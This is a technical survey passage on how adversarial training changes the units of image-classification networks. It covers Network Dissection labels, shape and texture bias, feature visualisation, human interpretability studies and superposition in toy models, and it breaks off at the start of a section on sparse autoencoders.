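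Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced the 256 units in its fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but no information was lost, because they made the mixtures with a rotation, which a later layer can undo exactly. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the mixtures and 51.9% with the original units. Network Dissection therefore measures how well concepts line up with single units, not how much the network represents. The result also counts against the view of Szegedy and colleagues that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of them.

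The method also can't label a unit whose concept is missing from Broden. And because it gives each unit only one label, a polysemantic unit can appear to have one meaning.

### Shape and texture in the network's decisions

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They trained the robust networks using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

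Before looking at single units, they tested whether the networks relied on shape or texture. They used cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues (2019), which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They counted only the images that a network assigned to one of those two classes, between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 per network. They also distorted ordinary photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly, much as Zhang and Zhu had done on smaller datasets.

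Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the standard network and then for the robust one.

| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5 → 39.8 | 69.8 → 43.6 | 76.1 → 57.9 |
| Shape chosen over texture | 26.4 → 65.3 | 25.1 → 65.6 | 22.2 → 70.4 |
| Accuracy on shuffled patches | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Accuracy on stylised images | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
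| Accuracy on black-and-white images | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |

On average, the robust networks chose shape 67% of the time and the standard ones 25%. Most of the distortion tests also suggest that the robust networks rely more on shape. However, the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on stylised images and barely better on black-and-white ones. In another version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. These chose shape 32% and 37% of the time, more than the standard network but less than the robust one, and were slightly more accurate than the standard network on clean images.

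Later work has cast doubt on the cue-conflict test. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the shape score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise just because the network has become worse at recognising textures. They also found that many of the images show one cue much more clearly than the other.

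The figures from Chen and colleagues partly rebut the first objection. Given the range of 669 to 877 images, each standard network classified at most about 230 images by shape, and each robust one at least about 435. The robust networks therefore gave more shape answers, not just fewer texture answers. But a cue-conflict image contains both cues, so a network that responds less to texture can classify more images by shape without being more sensitive to shape. The silhouettes are better evidence because they contain no competing texture. The robust ResNet-50 recognised over five times as many of them as the standard one, though still fewer than a quarter of them.

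Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that standard networks rely mainly on local shape. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they shuffled a 3 by 3 grid of patches, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts of objects. Adversarial training may therefore shift a network's reliance from small-scale to large-scale shape, at least as much as from texture to shape.

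### Smoother filters

Chen and colleagues then looked inside the networks and found, among other changes, that the filters had become smoother. They measured this by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights. A row of weights (1, 1, −1, −1) has a total variation of 2, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has 6. If noise changes four neighbouring pixels by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, the smoother row's output doesn't change, while the rougher row's changes by 0.4. A smooth filter blocks noise that varies from pixel to pixel but still responds to an edge.

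Adversarial training lowered the average total variation from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, although the first-layer filters still looked smoother. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the images, the first-layer activation maps became rougher in the standard AlexNet but stayed about as smooth in the robust one.

They also thought the robust first-layer filters looked less diverse, because many edge detectors were black and white rather than coloured. Gavrikov and Keuper found more diverse filters in robust networks, but they measured only 3 by 3 filters, mostly in deeper layers. The first-layer filters here are 7 or 11 pixels wide, so the two findings don't conflict.

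### From objects to colours and textures

Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, labelling each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU. The robust networks had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors in all three architectures.

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers tested | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Units tested | 1,152 | 5,808 | 3,904 |
| Colour detectors | +117% | +102% | more |
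| Texture detectors | +7% | +34% | more |
| Object detectors | −28% | −20% | fewer |
| Share of units that changed to colour or texture | about 11% | about 15% | about 10% |

The last row corresponds to roughly 130, 870 and 390 units. Each figure is best read as the difference between two totals, because Chen and colleagues compared separately trained networks, and a unit in one has no counterpart in the other. They instead describe the figures as units that change their role.

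The differences grew with depth. In AlexNet they were largest in the fourth and fifth layers, where the robust network had fewer object detectors and more colour detectors. The other two architectures showed similar trends. Most of the change is therefore in the layers where standard networks have most of their object detectors.

The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors than the standard one, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors, but 40 more sky detectors and 12 more ceiling detectors. Sky and ceiling are objects in Broden, although both are mostly smooth areas of a single colour. Without them, the number of object detectors would have fallen by more than 28%.

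Training on stylised images produces a similar shift. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on such images, in which texture doesn't predict the class. It chose shape 81% of the time, and it too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network. After further training on ordinary photographs, it went back to relying mainly on texture and gained object and part detectors. A likely explanation is that many object detectors in a standard network depend on fine surface detail, such as fur, and disappear when training makes that detail unreliable.

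Lower accuracy could also account for some of the loss of object detectors. The robust AlexNet was 17 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. Zhou and colleagues found that object detectors only began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, so a network that has learned its task less well may have fewer of them. Training without dropout, which switches off random units during training, also produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, although accuracy fell by less than one point. An underfitted standard network would be a useful control here too.

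### Fewer kinds of input per unit

Chen and colleagues also counted how many different concepts each unit detected with an IoU of at least 0.01. The average was 26.1 in the standard AlexNet and 22.4 in the robust one, a fall of 14%. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. The images that activated each unit most strongly looked more alike in the robust network. Units labelled "striped" in the standard AlexNet, for example, responded to curly patterns and dog faces as well as stripes.

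This is weak evidence against the idea that adversarial training makes units more polysemantic. An IoU of 0.01 is a quarter of the usual cut-off, so the 22 concepts include many slight overlaps. Many of the concepts are also related. A unit that responds to dogs will overlap with "head", "ear" and "leg", and probably with "cat", whereas a unit that responds to sky may overlap with little besides "blue". Replacing dog detectors with sky detectors would therefore lower the count even if no unit had become less polysemantic.

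### How texture detectors can help a network recognise shape

Robust networks rely more on shape, yet more of their units detect textures. This apparent conflict arises partly because Network Dissection tests for too few kinds of shape. Chen and colleagues suggest adding simple patterns, such as single lines and silhouettes, to its concepts. Without them, a unit that responds to a line gets the nearest available label, which may be a texture. In the robust AlexNet, units labelled "striped" responded to edges in the first layer and vertical bars in the second, and a network can build an outline from edges and bars.

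To find out what the units contribute, Chen and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and reran the cue-conflict test. A unit's shape score is the number of images the network had classified by shape but classified differently without the unit. Its texture score is the same count for images the network had classified by texture. In the standard AlexNet, the texture detectors had texture scores almost twice as high as their shape scores on average. In the robust AlexNet, the two scores were about equal.

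In the standard network, a fifth-layer unit labelled "cobwebbed" scored 3 for shape and 17 for texture, and helped the network recognise animals by their fur. In the robust network, a fifth-layer unit labelled "banded" scored 17 for shape and 19 for texture, and helped the network recognise knives and bottles by both their shape and their texture. But the standard network also had a unit that scored high on both. It was labelled "spiralled", responded to round things such as wheels and clocks, and scored 18 for shape and 22 for texture.

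These results are compatible with robust networks coding shape across many units, but they don't show it. Setting the "banded" unit to zero changed only about 3% or 4% of the robust AlexNet's shape answers, so most of those answers did not depend on that unit alone. That would also be true if each class had its own few shape units. Shape can also be spread over positions instead of units. The activation map of a single edge detector can trace the outline of a whole object, and a later layer can detect the outline from that one map.

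A standard network that classifies images mainly by texture may still have information about shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that intermediate layers may still encode shape when it doesn't determine the output. If so, adversarial training might mainly change which information the last layers use.

### Object detectors that respond to the wrong objects

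The loss of object detectors matters less if those units weren't detecting objects. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 500,000 adversarial images, each designed to make a network predict a particular wrong class. One unit in a standard VGG-16 responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. It did not respond to real birds that the attack had made the network misclassify as something else. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units respond to patterns that predict a class rather than to the object itself. Some of the dog detectors that a robust network lacks may have responded to such patterns too.

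They also proposed a measure of how consistent a unit is. Take the images that activate the unit, and let p_i be the share that belong to class i. The consistency is

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,a_{ij},\qquad a_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here d is the distance between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning, and σ controls how fast the similarity a falls with distance. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. With σ = 1, a unit that responds equally to two closely related classes at distance 2 scores 0.57, and one that responds equally to two classes at distance 4 scores 0.50. A unit that responds equally to k unrelated classes scores about 1/k. The measure matched volunteers' judgements of pairs of units about 84% to 89% of the time.

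In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) applied a version of this measure to the last convolutional layer of three networks before and after adversarial training.

| Network | All images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 → 0.0161 | 0.0116 → 0.0121 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 → 0.0287 | 0.0187 → 0.0220 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 → 0.0251 | 0.0133 → 0.0206 |

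Adversarial training hardly changed consistency on the whole image set and, if anything, lowered it slightly. On adversarial images, consistency rose in all three networks, by 4% in AlexNet and by 55% in ResNet-18, from 0.0133 to 0.0206. A unit that responded equally to 75 unrelated classes would score 0.0133, and one that responded equally to about 49 would score 0.0206, so even after adversarial training the average unit was far from responding to a single class.

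The training method makes the increase less surprising. Dong and colleagues used a one-step attack, trained on clean and adversarial images together, and added a loss term that penalises any difference between a layer's activations on an image and on its adversarial version, which directly trains units to respond to both in the same way. Ordinary adversarial training might produce a smaller increase, or none.

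### Whether the units become harder to interpret

Dong and colleagues also ran Network Dissection on their networks, evidently on the same layer. The table shows the percentages of units that matched a concept on ordinary images. The last column also includes colours, materials, parts and scenes.

| Network | Texture | Object | Any concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 13.3 → 20.7 | 17.2 → 16.4 | 38.7 → 42.2 |
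| VGG-16 | 11.9 → 18.0 | 34.6 → 30.9 | 62.4 → 64.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.7 → 21.3 | 33.8 → 33.8 | 57.5 → 69.8 |

In the networks of Dong and colleagues, texture detectors increased as clearly as in those of Chen and colleagues, but object detectors fell only slightly or not at all, and colour detectors were rare throughout. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues found the largest losses in the highest layers. Training is a more likely reason, because Dong and colleagues included clean images, and the two networks that Chen and colleagues trained on both clean and adversarial images also stayed closer to standard networks in their preference for texture.

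In these networks, more single units matched a concept after adversarial training, mostly because the networks gained units with texture labels without losing object detectors. This suggests that the training did not make single units harder to interpret. The share of units matching a concept also rose on adversarial images, from 13% to 40% in VGG-16, so a label found on ordinary images is more likely to hold under attack.

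In the networks of Chen and colleagues, the robust units lost more of their high-level labels, which makes it harder to explain a decision by pointing to single units. If a network has a dog detector, "the dog detector was active" briefly explains why it chose the class "dog". A list of edges, colours and stripes is longer and would fit other animals too. But each entry in that list may be easier to describe, because a robust unit responds to fewer kinds of input. The ten-unit test by Wong and colleagues is consistent with this.

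Texture labels may also be less reliable than object labels. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 39% of Network Dissection's texture labels and 75% of its object labels in the fifth layer of standard AlexNets. Raters were much more likely to accept texture labels written by people, so the low figure is due more to poor labels than to units that lack a clear meaning.

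## How well people can interpret the units of robust networks

Network Dissection can only compare a unit with a fixed list of concepts. Researchers have also tested what people can learn from images that activate a unit strongly, which are either photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm makes for the unit. Synthetic images are far more recognisable for robust networks than for standard ones, and in the largest study with human participants, the robust network's synthetic images made it easier to predict how units would respond. Photographs were still more helpful, though, and with them the robust network's units were about as easy to interpret as those of other networks.

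### Making an image for a unit

Feature visualisation searches for an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In its simplest form, it goes like this:

1. Start from random noise or a photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel value. For a channel, the activation is usually the average over all positions.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient.
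4. Repeat until the activation stops rising, which can take thousands of steps.

Optimizing an image to activate a unit is almost the same procedure as a PGD attack, except that it raises the unit's activation instead of the loss and doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. In a standard network, the quickest way to raise the activation is often a perturbation that means nothing to people. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) easily found images that strongly activated a standard network's units, but many of them still resembled the starting image or showed only abstract patterns.

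For example, suppose a unit reads a row of four pixels with the weights (3, −1, 1, −3). These are the sum of an edge pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), and an alternating pattern, (2, −2, 2, −2). In a photograph with an edge, the pixels might be (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1). The edge pattern then contributes 1.4 to the activation and the alternating pattern only 0.4, so on photographs like this the unit is mainly an edge detector. But the gradient equals the weights, so gradient ascent brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the second and fourth. This produces stripes one pixel wide, which don't look like an edge.

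Researchers add constraints to get recognisable images from standard networks. They often shift or rotate the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel turns into its opposite when it moves by one pixel, so its contributions cancel out over many steps, while a broad edge remains. Other methods search only among natural-looking images or smooth the gradients.

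But Engstrom and colleagues point out that constraints make it hard to tell how much of the image comes from the network and how much from the constraint. In the example, the constraint hides the unit's real response to stripes. Constraints also don't always help enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who popularised the method in 2017, found that even with several constraints, the units just before GoogLeNet's final layer didn't seem to match meaningful ideas.

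### Recovering an image from a whole layer

Engstrom and colleagues first tested how much the units of a layer jointly reveal about an image. They used the layer before the final one, which has 2,048 units in a ResNet-50. Starting from a source image x₁, they searched for a change δ that would make the layer's activations R match those of a target image x₂:

$$x_1' = x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

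The robust networks were ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 attacks, on either the full ImageNet or a reduced version with nine broad classes. The experiment altered a source image to give it the same activations as a target image. In a standard network, the new image had nearly the same activations as the target but still looked like the source. In a robust network, it looked like the target in its main features, whichever source was used. This also worked for targets from classes missing from the training data and for structured random patterns.

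They then limited the Euclidean length of δ. A short δ was enough to bring the standard network's activations close to the target's, but the robust network's remained a poor match until the limit was much larger than the training budget. Adversarial training directly restricts a network's responses only within that budget, so this is good evidence that it also changes them well beyond it.

Later work supports the result. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) reports that the more robust a network is, the more easily its activations can be turned back into images. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, repeated the inversion on CIFAR-10 and 150 ImageNet classes. To avoid relying on visual inspection alone, he also ran each original and its reconstruction through a third network, InceptionV3, and compared the activations.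 He concluded that the robust networks' features were closer to the real ones.

However, inversion can't show whether a robust network's features are concentrated in a few units or spread over many, because it depends only on distances between activation patterns. Randomly rotating the 2,048 units, as Zhou and colleagues did with the units of AlexNet, might make each new unit meaningless by itself, but it would preserve those distances, so inversion would produce the same images.

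### Images of single units

Engstrom and colleagues also visualised single units in this layer, without any constraint. Images from the robust networks showed easily recognisable features, and each unit's images showed the same concept whether they started from noise or from different photographs. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly, including for randomly chosen units. Images from a standard VGG16 were clearly worse, even with random shifts and rotations.

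Engstrom and colleagues used the same procedure to edit photographs, stopping as soon as the chosen unit was more active than every other unit in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs, for instance, while the rest of the photograph remained recognisable.

These images depend on individual units, so they are more relevant than inversion to whether single units are interpretable. But a random mixture of units might also produce a recognisable image, much as Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions could be as meaningful as single units, so recognisable images don't prove that the network's features line up with its units. A fairer test would check whether people recognise more in images of single units than in images of random mixtures. The comparisons were also visual, so they can't show how many of the 2,048 units a person would understand.

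### A test with 1,900 people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could use such images to predict a unit's behaviour. They compared nine networks that could classify ImageNet photographs, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. The others included GoogLeNet, newer and larger convolutional networks, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

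The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, picking a layer first and then a unit within it so that the late layers, which have more units, wouldn't dominate the sample. The study covered 767 units in all, slightly more than nine times 84, apparently because of follow-up tests.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images on one side of the screen that strongly activated a unit and nine on the other side that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant had to choose the one that activated the unit more. The 18 reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each participant also rated their confidence and found out after every trial whether they had been right.

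For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues took the 180 training images that activated it most strongly as candidates for the reference set and the next 20 for the test photographs. They did the same with the images that activated it least. The task therefore drew on only about 400 of more than a million images, all from the extremes of the unit's range, and the two test photographs usually differed a great deal.

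More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave over 130,000 responses. Each person had to complete practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones to check that they were paying attention. About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks. For each network and type of image, 63 people passed, which gave 30 usable responses per unit.

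Synthetic images were difficult to make fairly for different networks because researchers had mostly tuned the method on GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted it for each unit. They ran at least 2,500 steps of gradient ascent and added a term that favored differences between the nine images, so that the images would show more than one meaning if the unit had several. They gave this term as much weight as they could while the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They left out the vision transformers because no method they trusted worked on those networks.

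### Photographs and synthetic images

With photographs as reference images, people were right in about 80% of trials for each of the nine networks. Zimmermann and colleagues plot each network's average with a 95% confidence interval but don't list the values. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 80% means they know it in 60% of trials and guess in the other 40%.

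The study was large enough to detect a big difference between the two ResNet-50s but could have missed a small one. In a pilot study, the scores of different units had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If they varied as much in the main study, an average over 84 units would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, and the difference between two networks would have a margin of about 4.5 points. Zimmermann and colleagues considered 10 points the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Adversarial training therefore doesn't seem to make single units much harder or easier to interpret from photographs, at least in this robust network.

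With synthetic images, people did significantly and substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also scored higher on it than on all the other convolutional networks except GoogLeNet. Engstrom and colleagues had concluded by eye that adversarial training makes synthetic images more informative, and these results confirm it with human participants. But even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, and they are easier to obtain.

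Part of the gain may come from the robust network's lower accuracy. Across the networks in the study, scores with synthetic images tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no such relationship for scores with photographs.

The high scores also depended on the extreme test photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme ones for the standard ResNet-50 and for a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images with captions. When the test photographs were at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still very high, scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic references. The researchers didn't repeat this with the robust network, so its advantage with synthetic images might not hold for more ordinary photographs.

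People did not reliably find units easier to interpret when their activity was concentrated, either at one spot in an image or on a small number of images. Correlations between how well people understood a unit and the local contrast in its activation map, for example, ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14 across the networks. If adversarial training makes a unit's activity more or less sparse, that change alone is therefore little evidence of how well people will understand the unit.

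### Clear images of unclear units

The unit with the weights (3, −1, 1, −3) suggests why adversarial training would help with synthetic images but not with photographs. If adversarial training removed the alternating pattern, the weights would be (1, 1, −1, −1), and gradient ascent would produce a clean edge instead of stripes. But the ranking of photographs would hardly change, because the edge pattern already contributed most of the activation on them. People would learn much more from the synthetic images and about as much as before from the photographs, as they did in the study.

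A clearer synthetic image may therefore show only that the network's gradients have become smoother, which would also make saliency maps look more like what people perceive. A clearer image doesn't show that the unit represents a single thing. For example, if one unit responds to both cat faces and car bonnets, adversarial training could remove the noise from both patterns and leave the unit just as polysemantic. Gradient ascent might then produce a clear cat face every time because the cat pattern raises the activation faster. The term that rewards differences between images reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

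High scores with photographs don't show that a unit has one meaning, either. Suppose that half of the photographs that strongly activate a unit show cat faces and half show car bonnets. If a participant sees nine of these photographs, chosen at random, the chance that none is of the same kind as the test photograph is 1 in 512. The participant can nearly always find a match and answer correctly, although the unit is polysemantic. The equal scores of the robust and standard networks therefore don't show whether adversarial training changes the number of meanings per unit.

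On the other hand, the test may undervalue what synthetic images can reveal. Photographs that strongly activate a feather detector will mostly show birds, so a participant can match bird to bird without discovering that the unit responds to feathers rather than beaks. A synthetic image might show only feathers. In an earlier study from 2021, Zimmermann and other colleagues asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit, which requires knowing what the unit responds to. Synthetic images helped there too, but no more than photographs. That study didn't compare networks, so it doesn't show whether the clearer images of a robust network would have helped more.

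Synthetic images can also be misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable. This is basically because gradient ascent searches among all possible images, while the network normally receives photographs. A unit could respond to dogs in photographs and even more strongly to a checkerboard that never occurs in them. The synthetic image would then show the checkerboard, and someone who relied on it would not learn that the unit responds to dogs.

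Adversarial training doesn't rule this out, since it only restricts the network's behaviour close to the training images, and a synthetic image that started from noise can be very far from all of them. The best evidence that a robust network's synthetic images are reliable is that they showed the same things as the most strongly activating photographs in the units Engstrom and colleagues displayed, but this check still requires the photographs.

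### Scoring units without people

Testing every unit of a network on people would be very expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each trial, they compute the probability of a correct answer as

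$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\big(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big)-\big(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the corresponding sets of reference images. The function s gives the average similarity between a test photograph and a set, α is a constant fitted to some of the human scores, and σ turns the result into a probability. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to E⁺ and 0.40 to E⁻, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.45 and 0.50. The inner brackets are then 0.20 and −0.05, and their difference of 0.25 favours the correct answer. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 trials.

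Across single units, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the human participants, close to the limit of about 0.82 that noise in the human scores set for even a perfect method. The scores also predicted how easily people could interpret units they hadn't yet seen. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In a test with 236 new participants, the high-scoring units were much easier to interpret than random ones, and the low-scoring units were harder.

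They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as reference images. The robust ResNet-50 apparently ranked below the standard one, though the averages of all 835 networks ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. Like the human study, these scores show no clear benefit from adversarial training when people see photographs.

The robust network's score is a little surprising, because its lower accuracy would suggest a higher one. Across the 835 networks, more accurate ones tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also followed a ResNet-50 through standard training and found that its units were most interpretable after the first of 100 passes through the data, when its score reached about 0.93. They suggest that networks begin with simple detectors, such as ones for colours and basic shapes, and later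 replace them with more complex detectors that are harder to understand. Chen and colleagues found more colour and texture detectors in robust networks, so one might expect the units of these networks to be easier to understand too. Perhaps many of those detectors aren't as simple as their labels suggest, or the difference is too small to show up in the average.

Both the human and the automated test are based on the assumption that a network's features correspond to individual units, so units that share a spread-out feature might all score badly. The automated test can also score directions in activation space, which would help to detect this problem. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used it to score the dictionary entries of two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic advantage over the original units, but they considered this analysis exploratory and didn't use it to compare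 robust and standard networks.

More recently, in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They judge each model by how well it can control the neurons' responses as well as how well it predicts them. Even if a robust network did better on this test, its units could still be hard for people to interpret, just as the neurons themselves often are.

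*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers a better way to distinguish whether a unit's images are clear from whether the unit has a single meaning. It converts the example images for a unit into numerical descriptions of their content, then measures clarity and polysemanticity separately. Clarity is how easily a person can find a common theme in the examples. Another measure, redundancy, detects duplicate concepts. If someone scored a standard and a robust network this way on photographs, lower polysemanticity in the robust network would be much stronger evidence that each of its units represents one thing than a cleaner synthetic image would be.

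## How many features robust networks represent per neuron

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to several features, even if the images people make to visualize them look clear. Two studies from 2025 measured whether adversarial training changes the number of features per neuron. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that it reduces superposition in small artificial models and probably in ResNet18. Bereska and colleagues found that it can increase or decrease the number of features, depending on the network's width and the difficulty of its task. These results seem to conflict, but both could be right because the studies used different measures on networks with different amounts of spare capacity.

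### A model small enough to check

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues got around this by inventing the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, which they call its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into m neurons, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

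$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, and can give some features more importance than others.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. Suppose the two directions are 1 and −1, and b is 0. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8, which the second step turns into (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU replaces the negative number with 0, so the model recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. It also recovers (0, 0.5). The model fails only when both features are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and comes back as (0.3, 0). If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, the model fails on 1% of inputs. A model whose neuron represented only the first feature would lose the second feature on 10% of inputs.

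With five features and two neurons, the number of features the trained model represented depended on their sparsity. When the features were nearly always active, it represented only the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, spaced around a circle.

### What the overlap gives an attacker

Without superposition, the model's output for feature 1 depends only on input 1. With five directions spaced evenly around a circle, the sum behind that output (before b and the ReLU) is

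$$x_1 + 0.31\,x_2 - 0.81\,x_3 - 0.81\,x_4 + 0.31\,x_5$$

An attacker can therefore change the output for feature 1 without changing feature 1. The best ℓ2 attack perturbs all five inputs in proportion to these numbers. Their Euclidean length is 1.58, so the attack changes the sum by 1.58 times the budget, compared with 1 times without overlap. The squared error is 2.5 times as large, which equals the number of features per neuron whenever the directions all have length 1 and are spread evenly through the space. In practice, b is often negative and suppresses small amounts of interference, but many small perturbations can together exceed what it can suppress.

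Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes toy models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, using ℓ2 attacks a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per neuron. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks 80% as long as the input. They were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks, since other explanations of adversarial examples don't require superposition.

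### Changing one and measuring the other

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in 2025 with a model that compresses 100 equally important features into 20 neurons. They measured superposition as

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

which is the sum of all the squared weights divided by the number of neurons. A feature that the model represents has a direction of length about 1, and a feature that it ignores has one of length about 0, so the sum roughly counts the represented features.

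Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition by changing the sparsity of the data. They trained 30 models, with features active between 100% and 10% of the time, and attacked each one with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a striking dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should, if anything, make sparse models look more robust, because fewer of their outputs are active.

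They also tested the reverse direction by training new models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples. At a given sparsity, these robust models had fewer features per neuron than the standard ones. In one closely compared pair, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard model as in the robust one, though the features were arranged in a strikingly similar way. But the robust models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the number of features per neuron can't be the whole explanation even here.

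### Fewer features or smaller weights

The sum of squared weights can also fall without any loss of features. If every weight in a model with 2.5 features per neuron shrinks by 10%, the measure falls to about 2.0, although the model still represents the same features at the same angles. Bereska and colleagues raise the same objection. The overlap between two features has this weakness too, because it is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so shrinking all the weights by 29% would halve every overlap.

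Adversarial training plausibly shrinks weights, because smaller weights pass on less of any perturbation. The model would then do worse on clean data, where it would recover every feature as too small. To tell whether features disappear or only shrink, one has to measure the length of each feature's direction separately.

Elimadi (2026) did this for the same kind of model in the preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. Shrinking a direction of length 1 by 10% or 30% would leave it far above that limit. The robust models still dropped more features than the standard ones at all four sparsity levels he tested, between 0.78 and 0.90. Smaller weights therefore can't be the only reason the measure falls, at least in this range. However, he chose the range because the effect appeared consistently there. At a sparsity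 of 0.98 or more, both kinds of model represented every feature.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Neither measure works on a real network, where W doesn't exist and the features are unknown. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to estimate the features instead. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations a, turns them into a longer list z, and rebuilds the activations from it:

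$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + c), \qquad a' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z$$

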